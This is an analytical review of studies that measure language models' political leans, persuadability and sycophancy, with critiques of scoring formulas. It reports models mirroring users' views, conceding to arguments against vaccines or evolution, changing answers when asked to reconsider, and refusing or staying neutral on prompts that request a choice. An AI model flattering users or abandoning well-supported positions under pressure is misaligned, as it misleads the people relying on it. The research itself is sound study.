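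The researchers asked whether the same arguments persuade different models. For each argument, they calculated a model's "pro" share across all the prompts that contained it, and correlated these shares between models. The median correlation was 0.72 for models from the same developer's family and 0.51 for models from different families. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the same arguments persuade different models, because a "pro" argument usually appears alongside other "pro" arguments. Two models that simply sided with whichever position had more arguments would correlate strongly even if they differed in which individual arguments persuaded them. Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost no correlation with the others (0 to 0.17), which is puzzling because it had the second-highest open-mindedness score of the five models on the full benchmark.

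### Refusals that disappear

Claude Opus 4 was the only model that often declined to choose. It refused more than 30% of the time on 19 of the 107 issues, including American socialism (76.7%) and reparations for slavery (74.4%). The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. When the prompt included arguments, Opus 4 almost never refused.

Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained the model to refuse questions about its political views. To test whether arguments stop the refusals only because they change the task, an experimenter could add a paragraph of background on gun control without arguments. If the refusals also disappeared then, the change of task would be responsible rather than the arguments.

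Refusals also distort the baseline. The benchmark's figures list gun control among the issues of strongest disagreement, because Haiku supported it in 98.9% of answers and Opus 4 in only 14.4%. But Opus 4 refused in 75 of its 90 answers. In the other 15, it supported gun control 13 times and opposed it twice, so it nearly always agreed with Haiku when it took a side. Its bias score over those 15 answers is 0.73. This is not a precise measure of a preference, because the sample is small and the few answers a model gives when it usually refuses may be unrepresentative. It is still better evidence than the 14.4% "pro" share, which makes Opus 4 look opposed to gun control.

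### The open-mindedness score

Triedman and Shmatikov summarise each model's responsiveness in one number. For a single issue, it is

$$\text{open-mindedness} = \frac{100}{9}\sum_c w_c\,|p_c - p_0|\,F_c$$

where $c$ runs over the conditions with arguments. $F_c$ is 1 if the model's most common answer in that condition differs from its most common answer at baseline, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_c$ is 1 for one-sided prompts, 2 for three arguments against one, and 3 for balanced prompts. With either side favoured in the first two cases, the weights add up to 9. A model's overall score is the average across issues.

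The paper defines $p_c$ and $p_0$ as the shares of the most common answer in each condition. Under this definition, if a model's answers go from 100% "pro" to 100% "con", both shares are 1, so the difference is 0 and a complete reversal adds nothing to the score. In the paper's worked example, however, a model goes from 67% "pro" to 14% "pro" and the difference is 0.53, so both numbers are "pro" shares. Using "pro" shares makes more sense, but it is unclear which definition produced the published scores.

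Even the sensible version behaves oddly. These are the scores it gives some imaginary models:

| "Pro" share at baseline | Response to arguments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Falls to 55% "pro" whenever most arguments are "con" | 0 |
| 60% | Always follows the majority, and stays at 60% when the sides balance | 20 |
| 100% | Always follows the majority, and stays "pro" when the sides balance | 33 |
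| 100% | Always follows the majority, but switches to "con" when the sides balance | 67 |
| 100% | Switches to "con" after any arguments, including purely "pro" ones | 100 |

A model can score 100 only by rejecting a position after reading nothing but arguments for it. A model that starts with a firm view and abandons it whenever most of the arguments oppose it seems very open-minded, yet it scores 33. One that starts nearly undecided and follows the arguments just as closely scores lower, because its answers have less room to change. Excluding the balanced prompts, Haiku's answers on the statues would score 7 or 15, depending on whether its even split at baseline counts as "pro" or "con".

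The published scores range from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4 on the full benchmark, and from 5.7 for Grok 3 mini to 10.6 for Grok 3 on the ten contested issues. On a scale that seems to end at 100, these scores would indicate very stubborn models, yet Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that all nine are relatively open-minded. If a model that completely reversed itself on every issue would score 33, the published scores are equivalent to complete reversals on between 16% and 32% of issues, or partial reversals on more. If Triedman and Shmatikov used the formula as worded, even models that constantly reversed themselves could score this low.

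Refusals may also have inflated Opus 4's score. When refusing is the most common response at baseline, any answer that takes a side counts as a change of stance. If Opus 4 followed every majority on gun control and supported it when the sides balanced, that issue would contribute 62 points instead of 33. On the ten contested issues, which exclude the issues where Opus 4 mostly refused, its lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.1.

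A single score would mix a model's lean with its responsiveness, as the flip rate does, even with a better formula. Estimating the two separately for each issue would avoid this problem using the same answers.

### One-sided arguments

Other experiments have used only one-sided scenarios. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) had GPT-4 write one argument for and one against each of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire about political views. Four models rated their agreement with each proposition from −2 to 2, with ten runs for each setting. The table shows the average ratings when the argument was in the same prompt as the question. The last two columns, calculated from the first three, show the distance from the baseline to the midpoint of the two ratings with arguments, and half the gap between those two ratings.

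| Model | No argument | Argument against | Argument for | Effect of any argument | Effect of its direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | −1.04 | 0.39 | +0.06 | ±0.72 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | −0.58 | 0.79 | +0.39 | ±0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | −0.53 | 0.35 | −0.48 | ±0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.57 | +0.63 | ±0.25 |

All four models agreed more with a proposition after an argument for it than after one against it. But Llama 3.2 also agreed more after an argument against than after no argument, and for DeepSeek-R1 an argument in favour barely changed average agreement. In both models, the presence of an argument had a larger effect than its direction. An experimenter who compared the baseline with only one set of arguments would have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model.

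The arguments rarely changed the models' positions on whether "our race has many superior qualities" or whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public. The models changed position much more readily on whether charity is better than social security for helping disadvantaged people, and on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation.

In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tested five open-weight models on 30 historical, political and religious questions. Each question had three to seven arguments, each a single plain sentence, for a total of 132. All the arguments for a question supported the same viewpoint, which most of the models rejected at baseline. One viewpoint was that creating the Federal Reserve was bad for the United States.

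The arguments appeared either as a block of text or as a dialogue in which the model had supposedly already agreed with each one. Some prompts asked for "yes" or "no", others for "I agree" or "I disagree". A question counted as "convinced" if the majority of 50 responses was negative or neutral without the arguments and positive with them. These are the percentages of convinced questions when the prompt asked the question directly:

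| Model | Yes/no, block | Yes/no, dialogue | Agree/disagree, block | Agree/disagree, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.7 | 6.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.7 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0 | 3.3 | 53.3 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

The same arguments convinced gpt-oss-120b on 14 of the 30 yes/no questions when presented as a block of text, but on only two when presented as a dialogue. The block lowered its share of neutral answers from 57% to 23%, while the dialogue raised it to 77%. Adding arguments made Claude Opus 4 readier to take a side, but evidently it doesn't always have that effect on a model.

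### Responsiveness is not preference

If a model opposes a proposal, reads five arguments for it and then supports it, the change shows that the text affected the answer, but not which side the model prefers. A model with a weak preference against the proposal would change its answer, and so would a model that has a strong preference against it but responds strongly to arguments. In the log-odds model, the preference is present both before and after the arguments, so subtracting one result from the other cancels it.

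Evidence about the model's lean has to come from another source, such as its baseline stance, if it gives one. A mirrored test can also provide evidence by presenting equally strong arguments for the other side and comparing which set moves the model further from an even split. Kaur's design allows this comparison because it covers both directions, but Cisneros-Velarde's does not because each question has arguments for only one viewpoint.

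We learn more when a model resists one-sided arguments than when it shifts toward them. If a model still rejects a claim, such as the one about racial superiority, after reading only arguments for it, either its lean is strong or its responsiveness on that subject is low. But developers may have trained the model to reject certain claims whatever the prompt contains, and Kaur attributes some of the rigidity to safety training. Such a fixed rule would be a lean in the statistical sense, but we could infer little from it about how the model would decide related cases.

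### Persuasion or agreement with the prompt

A model may follow one-sided arguments because it gives weight to the reasons, or because it infers which answer the prompt favours and gives that answer. Either would produce the same shift. Kaur interprets the models' tendency to follow the arguments as sycophancy, while Cisneros-Velarde argues that it results from the arguments' content.

His evidence is a control in which he replaced each question's arguments with those for a different question. The share of positive answers mostly fell, often to about the baseline. With Llama 3.3 70B and a block of text, for instance, the original arguments had raised agreement from 3% to 47%, but with arguments from another question of the same class it was only 3%. In a few settings for Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, though, arguments from the same class worked as well as the originals.

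Most of the models stopped shifting when the arguments were about an unrelated subject, so they don't simply become agreeable after any list of assertions. This result doesn't rule out sycophancy. A model can't tell from arguments about the French Revolution what answer the user wants about NATO, so a sycophantic model would stop shifting too.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result with longer texts. Models read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors and then answered survey questions about subjects such as abortion and gun control. The share of changed answers ranged from 6.7% for gpt-oss-120b to 27.2% for Grok 4, with GPT-5 at 13.5%. In a follow-up on ten topics, conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's answers. When the researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each topic,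 the rate stayed between 83% and 90%, whether they removed 10 sentences or 200. They conclude that the general slant of a text matters more than its content on the topic. However, the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 77% of the answers, so relevant content seems to have been enough to produce most of the effect, though not necessary for it.

A model that infers a text's politics and answers accordingly would show this pattern. A model that draws conclusions about gun control from general arguments for limited government, as some human readers would, might also show it.

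#### Comparing reasons with bare assertions

An experimenter can remove the reasons and keep the pressure. If telling a model that the user is sure the statues should go moves it as far as three arguments for removing them, the arguments have added nothing. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran a comparison of this kind on multiple-choice exam questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered each question separately. Where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions:

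| What the second prompt contained | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 37.0% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.9% |
| The other copies' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

The first two conditions show that most of the changes would have happened without the reasoning. Its net contribution was under 4 percentage points, although this figure combines changes in both directions that partly cancelled out. In 9% of cases, the answer changed to another copy's answer only when the reasoning was present. These changes did not improve accuracy overall, since 146 wrong answers became right and 166 right answers became wrong.

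GPT-4o was already inconsistent on these questions, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for firm opinions. They also vary a lot between models. On the same exam, a request to reconsider changed 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74% of Qwen3-Plus's. But the design would be easy to apply to public controversies, and neither Kaur nor Cisneros-Velarde included a bare assertion or a simple request to reconsider.

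Alali and colleagues tested models with arguments for one side and for both. A short argument against a model's stance changed it in 45 of 216 cases, and a prompt with one argument for each side changed it in 37. Without Mistral 7B, the least stable model, the counts were 31 and 29 out of 192. If the models had been responding mainly to the argument's direction, adding an argument for the other side should have prevented many more of these changes. The arguments were only a few words long, such as a claim that Russia invaded Ukraine to stop NATO, and some of the two-sided prompts also altered the question. Still, much of the apparent persuasion may be instability under any change of prompt.

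#### Varying the quality and the source

Persuasion should depend on the quality of the arguments, whereas a sycophantic model can follow a weak argument as readily as a strong one. Kaur tested this with a collection of about 30,000 crowd-written arguments that already had quality ratings, and found that argument quality affected how often the models moved in the argument's direction. Sycophancy alone does not easily explain this result, unless stronger arguments also make the desired answer more obvious.

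Balanced scenarios largely avoid that difficulty because, with equal numbers of arguments, the prompt as a whole favours neither side and the model has no obvious answer to agree with. If improving one side's arguments changes the model's choice, the model is responding to their quality. The legal judges described earlier behaved this way when they favoured the stronger author.

A prompt can also pair the user's opinion with arguments against it. For example, it might include the user's support for school uniforms, followed by three arguments against them. A sycophantic model should move towards supporting uniforms, and a persuadable one towards opposing them.

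A lasting change of stance is evidence of persuasion only if it is more common with arguments than without them. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) measured whether changes of stance survived eight unrelated exchanges. Persuasion tactics increased the share of lasting changes for the GPT and Mistral models, but for the Llama model that share was highest when no tactic was used.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. For some of their successors, there are measurements of the agreement component alone. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a hint of the user's opinion to 500 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, without giving any reasons. Their score is

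$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user suggests yes})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user suggests no})}$$

A score of 0 means the hint has no effect. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.64, which means it answered "yes" 4.4 times as often when the user suggested it. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06 and tended to move away from the user's view when the user sounded certain. Hints generally affected the Claude models less than the others, but still had some effect. In a test of remedies, Claude Opus 4.6's score for confident hints fell from 1.40, a 25-fold difference, to 0.02 when the prompt made the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite.

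Bhalla and Gligorić report that that remedy did not suppress the models' responses to genuine evidence. This is a good reason to think that agreement and persuasion are separate tendencies in current models, and it suggests a way to measure them. If an experimenter applied the remedy and then presented one-sided arguments, any remaining shift would be more likely to come from the reasons given.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most agreed with the user far more often when the user argued than when the user merely asked. Argument quality mattered only when the model already had a position. Otherwise, weak arguments worked about as well as strong ones. An experiment meant to detect persuasion should therefore use issues on which the model has a clear baseline stance and supply arguments against that stance.

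## Judging, debating and choosing sources

Asking a model to take a side in a public controversy is close to asking for its opinion, even if the prompt supplies arguments. Some experiments instead give the model a task that its leaning could influence, such as picking the better of two essays, replying to a user who argues for one side, or choosing which news article to publish.

### Neutral answers and decisive verdicts

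Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, compared how often five models stayed neutral in different roles. They drew 905 questions from ten datasets on matters people disagree about, including moral dilemmas, personal tastes, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. Two examples are whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether parallel universes exist. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, the researchers generally kept only questions on which neither answer had more than 70% support.

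Each model worked in four roles:

- As an answer writer, it could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- As a pairwise judge, it read two essays of up to 100 words, one for each side, and either picked the more helpful, accurate and detailed one or declared a tie. Another copy of the same model had written both essays.
- As a scoring judge, it gave each essay a separate mark from 0 to 10. Identical marks counted as neutral.
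- As a debate judge, it read a three-round debate between two copies of itself and either picked a winner or declared a tie.

These are the percentages of neutral outcomes, averaged across the ten datasets:

| Model | Answer writer | Pairwise judge | Scoring judge | Debate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 13 | 33 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 11 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 0.4 | 29 | 62 |
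| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 6 | 61 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 0.3 | 38 | 23 |

On 100 topics from ProCon, the site behind MILLSTONE, all five models gave neutral answers 90% to 99% of the time but declared ties in only 0.3% to 18% of pairwise essay comparisons. The models gave neutral answers partly because they were offered a neutral option. Without that option, GPT-4o's share of neutral answers on these topics fell from 94% to 78%, by its own classification.

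In the pairwise test, the two essays have the same question, author and maximum length but defend different positions. Radharapu and colleagues count any outcome other than a tie as taking a stance. But judges are asked about quality, and two essays on live music are rarely equally good, so a judge can pick one without preferring its position. The researchers read transcripts and found that the judges put more weight on reasoning and presentation than on the position.

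A lean could still affect the result. If the neutral answers are a trained habit, that habit may not carry over when the model is asked to compare two texts, and even a slight lean could then decide between two similar essays. The model may also have written better essays for the side it favours, in which case an impartial judge would choose that side too.

The neutrality percentages can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't record which side won. A judge that picked a side at random for every question would score 0%, as would one that always favoured the same position. Radharapu and colleagues do report that the models tended to choose "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, and often preferred saving more lives in moral dilemmas. A bias score for each question, based on essays by several authors,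 would show how common such preferences are.

In one test, the researchers replaced the essays with a bare "yes" and a bare "no". On the ProCon topics, GPT-4o gave both answers the same mark 95% of the time, compared with 23% for full essays. This suggests that its verdicts depended on the essays, but nearly all the bare answers received a mark of 1, which made a preference hard to detect. On questions with conflicting evidence on the web, the two bare answers received the same mark only 55% of the time, so GPT-4o distinguished between some positions without arguments.

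The scoring judges may look more neutral than they are because their marks are coarse. Suppose a judge gives 8 to half of all essays, 7 to a quarter and 9 to a quarter, regardless of position. Two essays will then receive the same mark 37.5% of the time. Four of the five models had neutrality rates between 29% and 38%, so such ties could account for most of their neutrality.

The share of ties also depends on the format. Llama 3.1 8B almost never declared a tie between two essays but did so in 62% of debates. It compared two sides in both cases, so the difference must come from the texts or the wording of the prompts. When the researchers had each model judge debates between other models, its share of ties hardly changed. They infer that a judge's stance is probably inherent, but a judge can favour different sides while keeping the same share of ties.

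### Articles with a political slant

Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, recorded which side models chose. Seven open-weight models each wrote a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 US political topics. In a separate prompt, each model read its own two articles in random order, without being told the instructions behind them, and picked the one it preferred. In another version, it could also choose an article it had written without a political instruction.

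The table shows how often each model chose the Democratic article. The last column leaves out the choices of the neutral article.

| Model | Democratic share, two articles | Democratic share of partisan choices, neutral article available |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76% | 72% |
| GLM-4 9B | 74% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 68% |
| Ministral 8B | 59% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 74% |
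| Command R 7B | 52% | 51% |

With 1,000 topics, chance can easily move a share by 3 percentage points, so Command R's 52% is compatible with no lean. Llama 3.1 8B also split its choices almost evenly between two articles, but when it could choose a neutral article as well, it chose the Democratic article 49% of the time and the Republican one 17%. An even split between two articles therefore doesn't establish that a model has no lean. For example, if Llama often picked whichever article came first, the random order would have hidden its preference.

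For economic headlines, the models chose between a socialist and a capitalist article. The two Chinese models, Qwen and GLM, chose the socialist one 67% and 59% of the time, while the other models chose it 45% to 54% of the time.

These preferences may come from how the articles were written. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that articles from one perspective may simply seem less biased. In their main test, a user asked the model for a partisan article. In a variation, the system prompt, which sets a model's role, told the model to act as a partisan journalist. Phi-4 and GLM chose between the political articles much more evenly in the variation, although the judging task was the same, so at least part of their lean must have depended on how they wrote the articles.

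Ten annotators checked 500 of the economic articles after the researchers had masked words such as "socialism". The annotators identified the intended slant 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The models could usually identify the neutral article in a set of three, with 68% to 85% accuracy, but when they picked the article they preferred, they chose the neutral one only 27% to 40% of the time.

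### Arguing with a simulated user

What a model concedes in an argument can also reveal its leanings. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Claude Opus 4.6 played a user in five-turn conversations with each of 13 models. The 38 topics, all in Brazilian Portuguese, ranged from abortion and privatisation to veganism and the shape of the Earth. In the indirect version, the simulated user could not ask for the model's opinion. It argued for a claim in one conversation, argued against it in another, and explored both sides as an undecided user in a third. In the direct version, it asked for the model's opinion with increasing insistence.

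Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, graded the last reply in each conversation as agreement with the claim, disagreement, neutrality or refusal, and had to cite evidence from the text. In the indirect version, the tested model seldom stated an opinion, so Qwen judged how it responded to the arguments. For example, accepting the case for decriminalising abortion counted as agreement with the claim. Resisting that case could count as disagreement, and engaging with both sides without endorsing either counted as neutral.

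In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supporter of decriminalisation that it would stop playing devil's advocate. This could mean that it favours decriminalisation, or that it gives way to persistent users. A conversation with an opponent of decriminalisation can separate the two. If agreement with the claim counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and neutrality as 0, then

$$\text{lean} = \frac{v_{\text{for}} + v_{\text{against}}}{2}, \qquad \text{agreeableness} = \frac{v_{\text{for}} - v_{\text{against}}}{2}$$

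where $v_{\text{for}}$ and $v_{\text{against}}$ are the verdicts from the conversations with a supporter and an opponent. A model that endorses the claim in both conversations has a lean of 1 and an agreeableness of 0. A model that sides with each user has a lean of 0 and an agreeableness of 1.

The paper expresses the same comparison in categories. A model holds a position on a topic if all three conversations end on the same side, or if two do and the third is neutral or a refusal. It mirrors the user if it agrees with the supporter and disagrees with the opponent, whatever it tells the undecided user. These are the percentages of topics for six of the models:

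| Model | Position, direct | Mirroring, direct | Position, indirect | Mirroring, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3 | 23.7 | 55.3 | 36.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 55.3 | 31.6 | 60.5 | 23.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 60.5 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 55.3 | 21.1 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.6 | 21.1 | 10.5 | 86.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.1 | 34.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

Across all 13 models, the median rate of mirroring was 50.0% in the direct version and 78.9% in the indirect one, or about 1.6 times as high, although the paper's summary gives the increase as two to three times. The gap was smaller in a sample of about 300 individual conversations, where models had sided with a partisan user by the fifth turn in 71% of direct conversations and 78% of indirect ones.

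A model can often mirror users and still have leans of its own. When the user was undecided, the indirect conversations ended on one side for 438 of the 494 combinations of model and topic. Most of the combinations that count as mirroring must be among these 438, because mirroring is counted without regard to what the model told the undecided user. But the undecided user gradually pressed the model to say which side had stronger evidence, which is close to asking for an opinion, and most models took a side only at the end.

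To test how firmly the models held these leans, the researchers then sampled 200 of the 438 combinations and had a simulated user argue for the opposite side. Playing the user, Claude Opus 4.6 overturned 71% of the leans, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4, a smaller Brazilian model, each overturned about 59%. These rates are similar to the flip rates in the investment experiment, though here the counter-arguments came from a user who wanted agreement. When Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 were the models being tested, their leans changed only 6% to 27% of the time.

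On the 55 combinations where the model had stayed neutral with the undecided user, the three simulated users got the model to agree in 84%, 81% and 77% of conversations. The paper compares these two tests and concludes that argument quality matters only when the user argues against a position the model already holds. This conclusion is tentative, because the gap between the strongest and weakest user was 6 points in one test and 12 in the other, and chance could explain much of that difference.

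A model's resistance to a user's arguments is stronger evidence that it has a lean than its concession is that it has none. Some models conceded to users who argued against vaccines or evolution, even though they endorsed the scientific consensus when asked directly. A model that concedes on abortion may likewise have a lean that reappears when nobody is arguing with it.

The results for single topics are also noisy. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the verdict was the same 79% of the time. If each verdict repeats independently at that rate, all three verdicts on a topic will repeat only about half the time. The models' categories differed between the direct and indirect versions on 24% to 74% of topics, and some of those differences would probably have appeared if the researchers had run the same version again.

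### The same content from different sources

When a model judges essays or debates a user, one side may have better arguments. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, largely avoided this problem by keeping the content the same and changing the named source. They tested 12 mostly small models on choosing news articles, research papers and products. In the shopping test, the model chose between offers for the same product on two sites, with identical names, prices and descriptions. If it prefers Amazon to AliExpress whichever is listed first, the product description can't explain the choice.

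The news articles and research abstracts came in pairs with the same content but different wording, because two newspapers would rarely print identical articles. The two versions therefore differ slightly in style, and each source has to appear equally often with each version so that these differences cancel out.

Khan and colleagues compared every source with every other source in a set. A source's score was the share of its comparisons that it won:

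$$P_i = \frac{\text{times the model chose source } i}{\text{comparisons that included source } i}$$

If the names make no difference, every source should score about 50%. The researchers measured how far the scores varied around their average using the standard deviation. They did the same for direct questions, in which the model saw only two names and said which source was better. For sets of this size, a model that ranked the sources perfectly consistently would have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. These are the figures for four models:

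| Model | News, direct | News, indirect | Shopping sites, direct | Shopping sites, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

Khan and colleagues interpret a larger spread as a stronger preference, but the spread measures only how consistently a model ranks the sources. They set the temperature to 0, so even a slight preference could decide every direct comparison. In the indirect test, the wording of the articles and their position in the prompt can override a slight preference.

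When asked about the shopping sites, Ministral 8B ranked them with almost perfect consistency, but it showed almost no preference between identical offers from different sites. It may have ignored the site's name, or it may have almost always picked the offer in the same position, which would also give each site a score near 50%.

The researchers compared the direct and indirect rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Agreement varied widely between models and types of source, and they could not calculate tau for some models because every source had the same score. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but sources with more followers when it chose articles.

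Some disagreement between direct answers and indirect choices is reasonable because an indirect choice has a context that the direct question lacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health but only 19% when they were about computer vision, so one overall ranking of journals can't match both results.

#### Swapping the labels on real news

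The researchers also tested whether source preferences matter when the articles differ. They collected coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. Each model chose one of three articles, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Swapping the outlets' names serves the same purpose as swapping company names between sets of investment arguments.

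Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlet names on articles shifted their choices noticeably, and the models chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. An experimenter who tested only correctly labelled articles could mistake trust in an outlet for a preference for its political content. Telling the models to disregard their preconceptions about sources did little to reduce their preference for certain outlets and sometimes increased it.

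A preference between identical texts isn't necessarily a bias, because the models couldn't check an article's facts and an outlet's record is relevant to whether the article is accurate. The prompt also asked which article best met journalistic standards, which gives a model a reason to consider the publisher's reputation. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable.

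They did examine whether familiarity could explain the rankings. In public collections of training text, Fox News appeared in documents that mentioned "journalistic standards" more often than the BBC or CNN, but the models ranked it low and the other two high. The number of mentions is therefore not enough to explain the rankings, and what the documents say about each outlet may matter more.

### Remaining confounds

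None of these tasks isolates a lean completely:

| Task | Explanation it helps to rule out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Judging opposed essays | A trained refusal to state an opinion | One essay is better written, or the judge favours a position in the prompt |
| Arguing with opposed users | A general tendency to agree with the user | One user argues better, the conversation takes a chance turn, or the grader makes a mistake |
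| Choosing between sources | Unequal content | The source's name is relevant evidence, the model doesn't recognise it, or position hides the preference |

A program can count the choices in the judging and source tests, but a model has to interpret the debates, and the grading model's mistakes can look like a property of the model being tested. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, four graders read the same 300 conversations. All four gave the same verdict in 70% of them, and at least three agreed in 91%. Grok 4.2 labeled 21% of the conversations neutral, compared with 10% to 13% for the others, so a test graded by Grok 4.2 would have found fewer leanings.

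Graders can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a lean. A grader that overestimates support for legal abortion will inflate both $v_{\text{for}}$ and $v_{\text{against}}$, making the tested model appear to lean that way. A grader that scores politeness as concession will raise $v_{\text{for}}$ and lower $v_{\text{against}}$, making the model appear agreeable. The grader in this experiment, Qwen3.5-397B, was also one of the 13 tested models, so it graded its own conversations.

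Human readers could check a sample of the grader's verdicts. An experimenter could also have the grader read each transcript twice, once with the claim that abortion should be legal and once with the claim that it should be illegal. Verdicts of agreement and disagreement should swap, and neutral verdicts should stay the same. If the grader finds agreement with both claims, the grading is wrong.

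## Whether stated answers and scenario choices agree

Scenario tests take effort to build, and each has its own confounds. Researchers could ask the model directly instead if its stated answers reliably predicted its choices. If the two disagree, researchers have to find out why before treating either as the model's preference.

### Ranking the same values twice

To compare a model's stated values with its choices, researchers usually start by asking it in general terms which of two values matters more, for every pair on a list. They then present concrete dilemmas in which those values conflict and record the model's choices. They rank the values from each set of answers and use a correlation to measure how closely the two rankings match.

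Suppose the list contains truthfulness, privacy and protection from harm. When asked in general terms, the model puts truthfulness above both of the others and privacy above protection. It then decides 30 dilemmas, ten for each pair of values, with these invented results:

| Value | General comparisons won | Dilemmas won | Stated rank | Scenario rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 2 of 2 | 10 of 20 | 1 | 2 |
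| Privacy | 1 of 2 | 6 of 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Protection | 0 of 2 | 14 of 20 | 3 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $d$ is the difference between a value's two ranks. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 to 1. Here the differences are −1, −1 and 2, so their squares add up to 6 and $\rho$ is −0.5. The model's general priorities would be a poor guide to its decisions.

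Three values are too few to rely on, since two unrelated rankings would give a correlation of −0.5 or lower half the time. With 16 values, unrelated rankings give a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 about 95% of the time. Ranks also ignore the size of a difference, so protection would still come first if it had won 11 dilemmas and the other values 10 and 9. A ranking also assumes coherent choices, meaning that if a model puts truthfulness above privacy and privacy above protection, it also puts truthfulness above protection.

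### Comparing probabilities

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared probabilities instead of ranks. They wrote 23 general questions about matters such as moral dilemmas, financial risk, fairness and reciprocity, each with two competing principles. Ten paraphrases of each question showed how often a model favoured a principle in general. Concrete cases, which varied one feature at a time, showed how often it followed that principle in practice. The gap is

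$$D = |P(A \mid \text{context}) - P(A)|$$

where $A$ is the principle the model favours in general. A model that endorses a principle in 90% of the general questions and follows it in 50% of the concrete cases has a gap of 0.4.

The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1's gap was smallest for fairness (0.203) and largest for reciprocity (0.617). The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, although the prompts asked for one of two answers. It chose a side in concrete cases, much as the essay judges did after giving neutral answers.

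Some of the gap would appear by chance, as with the absolute score in the investment experiment. With ten general wordings and seven concrete cases, a model that answered at random with even odds would have an average gap of about 0.2.

Gu and colleagues also calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{KL} = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

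Here $q$ is how often the model favours the principle in general and $p$ is how often it follows it in context. The average divergence was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. The researchers conclude that context changes GPT-4.1's internal principles more deeply than Gemini's. But both measures come from the same counts of answers, so the divergence adds no information about a model's internal reasoning. It is more sensitive when the general answers are nearly unanimous. A fall of 40 percentage points gives a divergence of 0.34 if it starts from 70%, but 1.22 if it starts from 99%.

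The simple gap is easier to trust than the divergence, partly because some of the published divergences don't fit the formula. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reversed its answer completely, which should make the divergence infinite, but the published value is 2.514. On another, Gemini has a gap of 0.312 and a divergence of 0, which is impossible because the divergence is 0 only when the two distributions are identical.

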